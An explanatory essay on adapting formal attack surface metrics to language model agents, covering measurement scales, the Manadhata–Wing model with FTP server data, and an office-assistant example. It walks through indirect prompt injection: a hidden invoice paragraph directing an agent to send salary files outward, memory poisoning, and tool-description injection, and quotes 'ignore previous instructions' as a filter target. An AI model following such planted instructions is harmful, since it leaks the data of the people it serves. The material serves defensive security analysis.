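# Can attack surface metrics quantify how exposed a language model agent is?

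## What it means to measure how exposed an agent is

Security engineers have several ways to measure how open a computer system is to attack. An attack surface metric adds up the parts of the system that an attacker can use. Other measures estimate how long a break-in would take, or grade a single flaw, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does on a scale from 0 to 10. Engineers developed these measures for conventional software, where programmers decide in advance what the program may do with its input. A language model agent instead decides what to do next based on the ordinary text it reads. Some newer measures are designed for agents, including AIVSS, a draft severity score from the software security foundation OWASP. Judging any of these measures requires knowing how an attacker can reach an agent and what a good measurement would look like.

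### How text reaches an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. An agent connects such a model to tools, software functions for jobs like reading mail, fetching web pages or running code. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, decides what to do next and executes the action. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun, describes the loop in more detail. A user states a goal, and the model or a separate planner breaks it into steps and picks a tool. The tool runs, and the agent adds the result to its working record. The loop repeats until the agent meets the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

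That working record is the model's context, meaning all the text in front of the model when it picks an action. *CausalArmor* (2026) writes the context at step *t* as *C*ₜ = (*U*, *H*ₜ, *S*ₜ), where *U* is the user's request, *H*ₜ is material the operator supplies and trusts, such as standing instructions and tool descriptions, and *S*ₜ is a set of passages from outside sources. Although the notation separates the three parts, the model receives them as one run of text. Developers can put labels around the outside passages, which helps somewhat, but the labels are also just text in that input.

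*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

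### Prompt injection

The equivalent attack is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection), or the text can arrive in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.

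According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form across a range of applications in 2023. In a typical case, an agent working on a user's legitimate task consults an outside source. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text enters the same context as the user's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the attack to the lack of a boundary between the two. It concludes that the model may mistake planted text for any other component of the context, with instructions being the best-studied case.

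An instruction inside a document can be legitimate, as when an employee asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's memo. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats embedded instructions as necessary but not sufficient for an indirect injection, and uses authorisation to decide whether one has occurred. The same sentence can be a valid request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and whether the user meant to hand over that authority.

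*AgentSys* (2026) explains why indirect prompt injection can do more harm than the direct form. A user with no bad intentions can trigger it just by asking the agent to fetch something, and the agent often has powerful tools. One attacker can plant the same text on many pages and affect many agents without contacting them. Once the text is in an agent's working memory, it persists and can influence later steps. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) includes suppressed or falsified information among the possible effects, alongside unintended actions and leaks.

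### An office assistant in two versions

Suppose a company gives each employee an assistant with four tools. It reads the employee's inbox, searches the company's files, browses the web and sends mail from the employee's address. In version A, a person must approve every message before it goes out. Version B sends without asking. The two are otherwise identical, and neither needs approval to open a web page. (This matters, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Mail is not the only way out.)

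An outsider now emails the employee an invoice that contains a paragraph in white type. The paragraph asks the assistant to search the company's files for salary lists and send them to an address the outsider controls. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the invoice, and the paragraph enters its context alongside the employee's request. If the model follows the paragraph, it searches the files and then writes an outgoing message. The assistant is then a hijacked agent, one that carries out an attacker's instructions with its own permissions. Version B sends the salaries, while Version A shows someone a draft first, so the outcome depends on whether that person reads it closely enough to refuse.

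Many people could write that paragraph. Anyone who knows the address can email it to the inbox, and anyone who publishes a web page the assistant might open can put it there. The company's files can also contain it, because in most companies they include CVs, contracts and other documents from outside. Dehghantanha also counts attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on. For instance, an outsider who controls a supplier's mail account could send instructions that appear to come from a legitimate sender.

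### Vulnerability, exploit, severity, exposure and risk

People use these five words interchangeably in everyday speech, and official glossaries are not much more precise. The entry for *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions, one of which begins "a security exposure".

*Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a long-established centre for handling software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition suits agents because it covers design decisions as well as programmers' mistakes. The assistant's vulnerability is that strangers' mail enters the same context as the employee's requests, and the model may act on either.

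An exploit is something that takes advantage of a vulnerability. IEEE's *Exploit* defines it broadly enough to include code, data or a sequence of commands. In this example, the exploit is the white paragraph in the invoice, which is written in plain English.

Severity describes how bad a vulnerability is in itself, wherever it occurs. For example, a mail program flaw that lets a stranger read every stored message is as severe on an empty test machine as on a hospital's server. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, ties the base score to qualities that stay constant over time and across user environments, and warns against using that score alone to assess risk. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

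Exposure is a property of a particular system in a particular place. IADC Lexicon's *Exposure* reproduces a US government definition of it as the condition of being unprotected, which gives an attacker access to information or to capabilities useful for entering a system. NIST's *Exposure* gives two more definitions, the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk and the combination of a risk's likelihood and impact. For a deployed agent, exposure is best understood as how open the agent is to an attacker who wants to use it for their own ends, counting both the chance that an attempt succeeds and what success would allow. Version B of the assistant is more exposed than version A because the same invoice is more likely to make it send the salaries out by mail.

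Risk depends on more than exposure. Most of NIST's definitions of *risk* make it a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. One of them breaks likelihood down into how easy the exploit is and how often attackers are currently trying. Ease of exploit is also part of exposure, but the frequency of attempts and the harm to the organisation are not. A florist and an arms manufacturer running identical copies of version B, with the same access to mail and files, would be equally exposed. The arms manufacturer would still run the greater risk, because more people want what it has and the loss would do more harm.

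### What kind of number

A measure of exposure assigns numbers to agents, and the rule for assigning them limits how they can be used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Statistics it adds |
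|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Degrees Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and ratios, with a true zero | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, kelvins | Coefficient of variation |

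Each scale also permits the statistics in the rows above it. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses temperature to show how a claim can go beyond what its scale supports. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero point is arbitrary. Stevens later added a stricter class, the absolute scale, for counts and probabilities, which allows no transformation of the numbers.

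*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle behind the table. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a sound conclusion about length should not depend on which is used. Averaging ordinal grades can easily break this rule. Suppose an assessor grades flaws as low, medium or high and writes these as 1, 2 and 3. Agent X has three medium flaws, with a mean of 2. Agent Y has two low flaws and one high, with a mean of about 1.7, so X looks worse. But the grades show only order, so 1, 2 and 10 would be equally valid. With those numbers X still averages 2 but Y averages 4, so Y looks worse. Comparing medians avoids this problem, because X's median is medium and Y's is low under either numbering.

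Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, but he noted that the mean becomes more misleading as the steps between ranks become more unequal. Anyone who averages ordinal scores should therefore give readers a reason to think the steps are roughly equal.

Even a count, which is on an absolute scale for the thing it counts, can be on a much weaker scale as a measure of something else. A house with ten doors has exactly twice as many doors as a house with five, but that doesn't make it twice as easy to burgle.

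### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes *test-retest* reliability as how stable scores remain over time and *inter-rater* reliability as how far different assessors agree. Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. *SPHERE* (2025) makes the standard point that a measure can be reliable without being valid. As an extreme example, everyone who counts the pages in an agent's manual will get the same number, but that number has little to do with how exposed the agent is.

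Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this theory to security testing of AI systems. They distinguish among a broad concept such as safety, the precise definition a researcher adopts, and the procedure that produces the number. Either the definition or the procedure can be wrong. Their deliberately silly example of a bad definition counts a system's response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A researcher could measure that perfectly and learn nothing about safety. More data would not help, because a larger sample reduces random variation but does not correct the definition.

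Validity also depends on how people interpret and use a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about examinations, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of that interpretation and use, not of the test itself. A score could be good enough to compare two versions of one assistant but useless for comparing assistants from different makers. Messick's two main threats to validity apply directly to measures of exposure. A measure can leave out part of exposure, for example by covering the chance of a hijack but not what the hijacked agent could do, or it can respond to something other than exposure.

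### Five tests for a measure of exposure

These ideas yield five questions that one can put to any proposed measure.

1. Does it change when exposure changes? The two versions of the assistant provide a check. The approval step gives an attacker no new power, and it will sometimes stop a bad message, so a measure of exposure should put version B above version A. It should also hold still when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when a developer renames a tool.

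2. Do independent assessors agree? Two people who score the same agent from the same documents should reach roughly the same result. If the measure comes from staged attacks, repeated runs should agree as well, within the variation one expects from a model whose output is partly random.

3. Does its arithmetic suit its scale? Sums and averages need equal steps, and "twice as exposed" needs a true zero. A practical check is to renumber the inputs in a way their scale permits, as with the low, medium and high flaws above, and see whether the conclusion survives.

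4. Does it predict observed compromises? *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) places this under criterion validity, the correlation between a score and some outside evidence of the same attribute. For agents, the outside evidence would be a record of which ones attackers later hijacked and what they did with them. Such records need careful reading. Attackers try some targets far more often than others, so a bare count of incidents follows risk more closely than exposure. The fairer comparison is between agents that have faced similar attempts.

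5. Can someone lower it without making the agent safer? Examiners know a version of this problem. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for whatever makes test items easier for candidates who lack the skill, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the modern case of a candidate who copies an AI's answer. A developer can do something similar by blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The agent will then do better on any test built around that phrase, while attackers, as David C points out, have endless ways to reword it.

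## The formal attack surface of a software system

In 2003 Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed judging a program's security by counting the features that attackers tend to use, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. He called the result the attack surface, and other researchers later gave it an exact definition. The simplest alternative, counting known bugs, leaves out the bugs nobody has found yet and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

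### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing used the idea to compare versions of one system. They listed twenty kinds of Windows feature that give attackers an opportunity, such as open network sockets, running services, guest accounts and files that any user may change, and gave each kind a weight. An open socket counts 1.0. A named pipe, another way for programs to exchange data, counts 0.8 because outsiders usually can't reach one over the internet. An installed service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. The weighted total is the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

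Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. After the team applied Microsoft's security checklist, which involves switching off services and removing accounts, the score fell to 395.4. Windows 2000's score fell from 342.2 to 305.1 in the same way. These drops match users' experience that machines set up according to the checklist were not infected by the Code Red worm.

Howard and colleagues were wary of their own total because a system with many open sockets and no guest accounts could score the same as one with many guest accounts and no open sockets, although the two have quite different weaknesses. They recommended comparing one kind of feature at a time, and called it a big mistake to compare a Windows score with a Linux score. A low score that comes from features being off by default also lasts only until the owner turns them on.

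In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe an attempt to apply Howard's method to four versions of Linux. Howard had chosen his features and weights from long experience with Windows, and they found no systematic way to do the same for another system, so they gave all fourteen of their Linux categories equal weight. They wanted a definition that someone without Howard's expertise could apply.

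### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Their definition treats the system *s*, and everything around it, as input/output automata. Each automaton has a set of states and three kinds of action: input actions, which its surroundings trigger; output actions, which pass data to the surroundings; and internal actions, which are invisible from outside. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it can run, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards.

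The environment of *s* is *E*ₛ = ⟨*U*, *D*, *T*⟩. Here *U* is a user, who stands for the attacker, *D* is a store of data such as files and cookies, and *T* is the set of other systems that *s* might deal with. An attacker can use four kinds of resource:

- **Entry points** are methods (functions in the program's code) that receive data from the environment. A *direct* entry point is an input action of *s* that matches an output action of *U*, of *D* or of a system in *T*. An *indirect* entry point is an internal action *m* that gets its data from another entry point *m*₁. Formally, the postcondition of *m*₁ implies the precondition of *m*, and some data item appears in both.
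- **Exit points** are methods that send data out. A direct exit point is an output action that matches an input action in the environment, and an indirect one passes its data to another exit point.
- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets. Every channel appears in the precondition of at least one direct entry or exit point.
- **Untrusted data items** are lasting items in *D* that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes.

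In a mail server, the function that reads a login name from the network is a direct entry point, and the function that then checks the name is an indirect one. A function that writes to the log is an exit point. The network port is a channel. The stored messages are untrusted data items, and so are the server's own configuration files, because someone who managed to alter them could change what the server does. (By the same definition, the invoice in the office assistant's inbox is an untrusted data item.)

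The attack surface of a system *s* is the triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩, where *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels and *I* the set of untrusted data items. System A has a larger attack surface than system B, in the same environment, if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's and at least one of them contains something more. This leaves many pairs of systems unranked, such as when A has a socket that B lacks and B has a file that A lacks.

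### From a set to a number

Some resources are more useful to an attacker than others, so Manadhata and Wing weight each one by its damage potential-effort ratio. Damage potential is the technical harm an attacker can do by using the resource, such as gaining control of an account, and excludes money lost. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource. They estimate damage potential from the privilege a method runs with, a channel's protocol, or a data item's type, and they estimate effort from access rights in all three cases.

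Writing *der* for the ratio, the measurement is

⟨ Σ *der*(*m*) over all *m* in *M*,  Σ *der*(*c*) over all *c* in *C*,  Σ *der*(*d*) over all *d* in *I* ⟩.

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) did this for programs written in C. They counted a method as a direct entry point if it calls any of a fixed list of library functions that bring in data, and used a similar list to find direct exit points. They then marked where the code changes the program's privileges and where users log in, so that a software tool could determine which methods run at which level. A method that can run at several levels counts once for each combination. To find channels and data files, they ran the programs and observed which ones they opened.

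This procedure misses some resources, such as a file that a program opens only in circumstances that never arise during the test. The team also had no tool for tracing indirect entry points automatically and identified none in the two programs described below. Their totals are therefore underestimates.

### Two file servers

Those two programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, let users transfer files over a network using the File Transfer Protocol (FTP). They are close in size, at 28,000 and 26,000 lines of code. On the Unix systems where they run, the *root* account can do anything. The team gave a damage potential of 5 to methods running as root, 4 to those running under ProFTPD's special account, and 3 to those running as an ordinary logged-in user. For effort, it gave 5 to methods that only root can call, 3 to those that require a login, and 1 to those open to guests, anonymous users or people who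 have not logged in. The table applies these weights to the published counts.

| Server | Method runs as | Who can call it | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root | root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.00 |
| ProFTPD | root | logged-in user | 25 | 5/3 | 41.67 |
| ProFTPD | root | anyone, before login | 27 | 5/1 | 135.00 |
| ProFTPD | special account | logged-in user | 10 | 4/3 | 13.33 |
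| ProFTPD | special account | anyone, before login | 19 | 4/1 | 76.00 |
| ProFTPD | special account | anonymous user | 10 | 4/1 | 40.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | logged-in user | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | anyone, before login | 39 | 5/1 | 195.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | logged-in user | 14 | 3/3 | 14.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | anonymous user | 14 | 3/1 | 42.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | guest | 41 | 3/1 | 123.00 |

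Manadhata and colleagues report attack surfaces of ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ for ProFTPD and ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩ for Wu-FTPD, where the three numbers measure methods, channels, and data. (The ProFTPD method rows add up to 322.00, not 312.99, but the order of the two servers stays the same.) ProFTPD has the smaller method surface, and Wu-FTPD has a slightly smaller data surface. They tie on channels because each server opens one channel that anyone can connect to.

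The three numbers stay separate because there is no standard way to convert between methods and files. An administrator decides which dimension matters most and compares the servers on that. Someone worried about an attacker taking over the machine would look at methods and choose ProFTPD. Wu-FTPD's method score is about 25% higher than ProFTPD's published one, but this doesn't mean attackers will succeed 25% more often. The individual contributions to a score are often more useful than the total. Half of Wu-FTPD's method score comes from 39 entry and exit points that run as root and are open to people who have not logged in, so a developer could start with those.

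### What the theorem proves

Manadhata and Wing also prove a link between the attack surface and attacks. They define a potential attack on *s* as any sequence of actions, by the system and its environment together, that includes at least one input or output action of *s*. Let *attacks*(*s*) be the set of all such sequences. The theorem is that if A has a larger attack surface than B, then

*attacks*(A) ⊃ *attacks*(B).

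Every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one more. The proof assumes that both systems face the same attacker in the same environment and are identical apart from the resources on their surfaces. It also assumes that every action can run in some state the system can reach. Under these assumptions, any sequence of actions that works on B also works on A, because A can do everything B can. A also has a method that B lacks, and some sequence of actions on A uses that method, so that sequence is impossible on B.

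A companion theorem covers two versions that have the same resources but different weights. If a resource is more damaging or easier to use in the first version, then every potential attack on the second is also possible on the first. Here the first version might not allow any additional attacks, so the result is ⊇ instead of ⊃.

Both theorems are about a program and a version of it with something added or made easier to use, so neither applies to the two FTP servers. The servers are different programs with different methods, so neither attack surface contains the other, and a higher total is not enough for the theorems to apply.

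They also don't measure how likely an attack is. The definition of a potential attack is so broad that it includes an honest user logging in and downloading a file. Manadhata and Wing deliberately left the attacker's skill and resources out of the model so that the result would depend only on the system's design. Adding a method allows new sequences of actions, but perhaps none of them would harm anyone.

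The measurement leaves out likelihood for a related reason. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each event by its consequence and add up the results. Manadhata and Wing compare their sum to this, treating the ratio as the consequence and *p*(*m*) as the probability that method *m* has an exploitable flaw. Since nobody can estimate that probability well, they set it to 1 for every method and do the equivalent for channels and data, so they calculate the triple as if all of them had exploitable flaws.

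They point out that a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores 1,000, while a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999 scores 999, even though most people would consider the second system less secure. They respond that the metric is for comparing similar systems, where they don't expect such extreme differences.

### How well the metric has held up

Manadhata and colleagues first surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels are the right dimensions of an attack surface, and 85% agreed about data. Fewer, 70%, agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates which resources attackers will use, and 20% disagreed. Only 45% accepted a channel's protocol or a data item's type as a sign of damage potential. Some of those who disagreed thought damage potential depends on the method that processes the data,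 regardless of how the data arrives.

The team then analyzed 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006. These yielded 202 observations, because many bulletins cover several flaws or several versions of Windows. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. As the ratio implies, severity ratings tended to be higher for flaws in methods with higher privileges and lower for flaws in methods that require more access rights. But Microsoft considers a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it when it sets these ratings, so the agreement shows that the ratio resembles the way Microsoft's experts judge severity. This is weaker evidence than a match with actual break-ins.

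Manadhata and Wing also checked the metric against security patches. They expected a patch to lower the measurement, and most of the patches they examined in programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD did. It was unlikely that every patch would, because one that only adds a missing length check doesn't change the number of entry points, their privileges or their access rights.

The most persuasive evidence comes from computer worms. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and Sasser did not affect that version. The Zotob worm failed against Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 for a similar reason. In both cases, making the interface harder to reach protected machines from an attack that Microsoft could not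 have known about in advance. But people chose these examples because they support the idea, and they can't show how often a smaller surface makes no difference.

Less evidence supports the FTP scores. In 2007 Manadhata and colleagues stated that they had not validated the scores and left a comparison with real attacks to future work. They did note that ProFTPD's developers had set out to build a more secure server after years of fixing bugs in Wu-FTPD.

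Later studies mostly test a different claim, that vulnerabilities cluster on or near the attack surface. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimates which code is on the surface from crash reports, which record the functions that were running when a program failed. On Windows 8, the estimated surface included 48.4% of the program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Files on the estimated surface therefore had nearly nineteen times as many vulnerabilities on average as files off it. When researchers tried the same approach on Firefox, 8.4% of the source files contained 72.1% of the vulnerabilities. A separate study of 271 vulnerable Firefox files found no difference in severity between flaws on the surface and flaws elsewhere.

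These results are a good reason to inspect the surface first, but they don't validate the triple. Nobody in these studies added up damage potential-effort ratios or used them to predict which of two products attackers would break into. People looking for flaws may also find more of them in code that runs often, which is the code that shows up in crash reports.

### Who chooses the weights?

The FTP ranking depends on the numbers 5, 4 and 3, and Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that the exact choice is subjective. To test how much the choice matters, they kept the order of the privilege levels and access levels fixed and varied the gaps between them.

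ProFTPD scores 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6 when the gap between privilege levels is 2 and the gap between access levels is 17. The ranking reverses when the privilege gap is 17 and the access gap is 6, with ProFTPD at 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD at 1,672.1. Wu-FTPD always has the larger surface when the privilege gap is 1 or 2, and ProFTPD always does when it is between 15 and 20. For privilege gaps between those ranges, which system has the larger surface depends on the access gap.

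The FTP comparison fails the renumbering test from the previous section if the privilege levels indicate only an order. Manadhata and Wing, however, describe their measure as a ratio scale. On a ratio scale, giving root a 5 and an ordinary user a 3 means claiming that root allows five-thirds as much damage as an ordinary user does. They offer no measurement to support that claim.

They advise users to choose a medium gap for privileges and a medium or large one for access rights, so that both affect the result. Following this advice doesn't show that the resulting order is correct. It is better to check whether the order stays the same across a range of weights. In a second comparison, between the mail servers Courier and Cyrus, Courier had the larger method score for almost every choice of weights, because it had many more entry and exit points. An administrator can put some trust in that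 ranking but should treat the FTP ranking as undecided.

Later designers have faced the same problem. In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe built a website metric that testers can use without seeing the source code. It records 22 features, including cookies, forms, file uploads and content from other sites, as a vector and uses the vector's length as the score. The music site last.fm scored 35.74 and a simpler site 14.63. The designers weighted the features by their own estimates of importance, and they recommend that future versions use weights based on evidence.

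Because the metric counts methods, a programmer can also game the score. Merging ten entry points with the same privilege and access rights into one large function cuts their contribution by nine-tenths, but an attacker can still send the program the same data.

### Careful code and careless code

In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) deliberately measure a system's "exposure" to attacks and not the quality of its code. Two programs can therefore have identical attack surfaces even if experts wrote and tested one of them and the other is full of mistakes. They argue that every large program ships with flaws that nobody knows about, so a developer should limit what those flaws can do as well as try to remove them. A measure based on known flaws would miss the unknown ones.

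This is a fair defence of the metric as a tool for developers, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between products, who cares about the combined effect of attack surface and code quality. Heumann and colleagues note that code quality, security mechanisms and user behaviour all affect security independently, so the expected link between attack surface and vulnerability may not appear where these differ. Their own score includes a few security mechanisms. For example, 10 points are added to a website's score if testing suggests that it fails to check its input properly.

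The Attack Surface Score, which appeared in 2025, also uses information about known flaws. It starts from the damage potential-effort ratio and the findings of a code analysis tool, then draws on CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and CWE, a catalogue of common types of weakness. It normalises the result to a number between 0 and 1. Its developers tried it on programs ranging from a simple Java application to complex business software.

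A fixed range makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't justify the weights behind them. A program that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as exposed as one that scores 0.4. The original measure also has the useful property of depending only on the system and its environment, which is lost when the catalogues are used. A score that includes known flaws can change when someone publishes a new one, even if the program and how people use it haven't changed.

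### Forty-eight definitions

People who use the term "attack surface" often mean something other than Manadhata and Wing's triple. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that contain the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The works that did define it together gave 48 definitions. The paper sorts the definitions that other works had cited into six themes, including the system's methods and data, the paths that data can take through it, and a list of its available features.

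Some of these themes are incompatible. In one, the attack surface consists of the vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach, so a program without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. Under Manadhata and Wing's definition, the same program still has one if it receives any data from outside. In another theme, the surface consists of the defences, such as firewalls, so reducing it would make the system less safe.

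Theisen and colleagues regard the definition by Howard and colleagues as canonical, but they advise writers to choose whichever theme of definition suits their field and to say which they mean. Inconsistent usage doesn't invalidate an exact definition, but a claim such as "we cut our attack surface by 40%" has no clear meaning until the speaker explains what they counted.

### Can anyone measure software security?

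Some critics doubt that any number can describe how secure a program is. An engineer can load a steel beam until it bends and then work out a safe limit for similar beams, but software has no comparable margin. A program may run safely for years before one overlooked line gives an attacker full control. A sum over hundreds of entry points can't identify that line, and no amount of testing proves that the next flaw will be hard to find. Heumann and colleagues, citing a 2009 paper by Verendel, call the meaningful quantification of security an open problem.

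Researchers who developed attack surface metrics accept much of this. Manadhata and colleagues cite a 2001 workshop on rating security systems, which concluded that no single metric would succeed and that people would need several. Howard and colleagues advise starting with what one can count and using the numbers only for relative comparisons, which also means analysts don't have to assign probabilities to attacks.

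The doubts apply fully to a single score for a product, or to a ranking of two unrelated products, because the validity of both depends on where the flaws are. Comparing two versions of one program requires much weaker assumptions. If a developer removes an entry point and changes nothing else, the attacker loses some sequences of actions and gains none, wherever the flaws are.

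## Counting entry points when the input is natural language

The formal definition of an attack surface covers any program that exchanges data with its surroundings, so an analyst can apply it unchanged to an agent and get a usable inventory. Weighting the items and adding them up is harder.

### An inventory of the office assistant

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a memory by letting it save notes, which its software loads at the start of every new task. The assistant now has five tools, for reading the inbox, searching the company's files, opening web pages, sending mail and saving notes. The company keeps the notes in its file store, along with the descriptions the model uses to understand what each tool does.

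Text enters through six functions, each of which is a direct entry point.

| Text that enters | Channel | Untrusted data item? | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Connection to the mail server | Yes | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages | Connection to the web | No | Anyone who publishes a page |
| Company files | Connection to the file store | Yes | Staff, who often save documents from outside |
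| Saved notes | Connection to the file store | Yes | The assistant |
| Tool descriptions | Connection to the file store | Yes | The company's developers |
| The employee's requests | Chat window | No | The employee |

The function that assembles the context is an indirect entry point, because it gets its data from the other six. The exit points include the functions that send mail, save notes and reply to the employee. The function that opens web pages is also an exit point, since the address it requests can carry data out. If the model runs on another company's computers, the call to the model is both an exit point and an entry point, because the whole context goes out and the model's choice of action comes back.

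Two entries in the table require judgement. Manadhata and Wing count only lasting data items, because the entry points already account for anything transient. A web page arrives as another system's reply, so the table counts the function that fetches it and not the page. Counting pages as lasting data because they sit on a server between visits would mean listing every page on the web. For mail, it is more sensible to count the inbox once than to count each message, as the definition requires, because an inbox of 40,000 messages would add 40,000 items and the assistant's score would rise whenever a newsletter arrived.

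The theorem about potential attacks applies only weakly to language model agents. It compares systems that differ only in their attack surfaces, but adding a tool also adds its description to the context, which changes what the model reads at every step. The theorem still holds if the analyst assumes that the model might produce any output, since a new tool can then only add possible sequences of actions. But under that assumption any message could lead to any tool call, and the theorem doesn't show which calls are likely.

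### What effort means when anyone can send an email

In the formal metric, effort depends on access rights, which were scored from 1 to 5 in the file-server comparison. An outsider needs no rights to email the assistant or publish a web page, so both sources get a 1.

The remaining effort is in persuading the model. Two messages to the same inbox might both ask for the salary lists, one bluntly and the other as a step in the company's payroll procedure. Both need the same access rights, but one may work where the other fails, and the result could differ with another model. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on the model and the wording, so nobody can determine it by examining the inbox alone.

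*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a developer who runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customers' emails. The attacker, a malicious customer with little technical skill, needs only a convincing message with instructions hidden in an attachment. The paper rates the likelihood of manipulating the model as high, and it stays high under every control the paper considers, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

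Access rights can also make a source look harder to use than it is. Only the assistant can write to its saved notes, so they would get a high effort score. But an outsider whose email gets the assistant to save an instruction puts that instruction into every later task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA that plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, without write access. Only 2.3% of the attack papers it covers assume write access to memory. Of the 77 papers that state the attacker's level of access to the model, 27.3% require none and another 51.9% require only the ability to query it. According to the survey, attacks that need so little access are also the most convenient to study.

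The other half of the ratio has a related problem. Damage potential depends on a method's privilege, and the assistant's mail-reading function may have permission only to read mail. But the text it brings in can cause the model to use any of the five tools, and the same is true of text from a web page or a file. Each source therefore has the same damage potential *D*, which is whatever a hijacked assistant could do. If *n* sources are open to anyone, each with an effort of 1, their total is

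*D*/1 + *D*/1 + … = *nD*.

The weights have stopped distinguishing one open source from another, and the measurement is just a count of sources multiplied by a constant.

The metric leaves out the difficulty of exploiting a flaw because it assumes that every method has an exploitable one. Dehghantanha recommends a similar assumption for agents, that "any malicious instruction reaching the model may be followed". This is a sound basis for designing an agent, because it leads the developer to remove sources and limit tools instead of trusting the model, but it is a poor basis for comparing agents. If an analyst assumes that every method in a file server is exploitable, the server's resources still differ in their access rights. An agent's most important sources are open to everyone, so under the same assumption almost nothing distinguishes them.

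### Sources, tools and routes

Four of the assistant's sources can contain text written by outsiders: mail, web pages, company files and saved notes. Adding these to the five tools gives a total of 9. But text from any of these sources can lead the model to use any tool, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 routes from a source to a tool.

Now suppose the company replaces its web-browsing tool with one from an outside supplier, who also writes the tool's description. There are still five tools, but the description is a fifth source of outside text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, list such descriptions among the things that can steer an agent's next action, along with web pages, memory and reusable skills. The sum of sources and tools rises from 9 to 10, while the number of routes rises from 20 to 25. With *s* sources and *t* tools, there are *s* × *t* routes, so each new source adds *t* routes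 and each new tool adds *s*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that the attack surface grows with the product, not the sum, of the tools, memory, credentials and other things an agent adds to a model.

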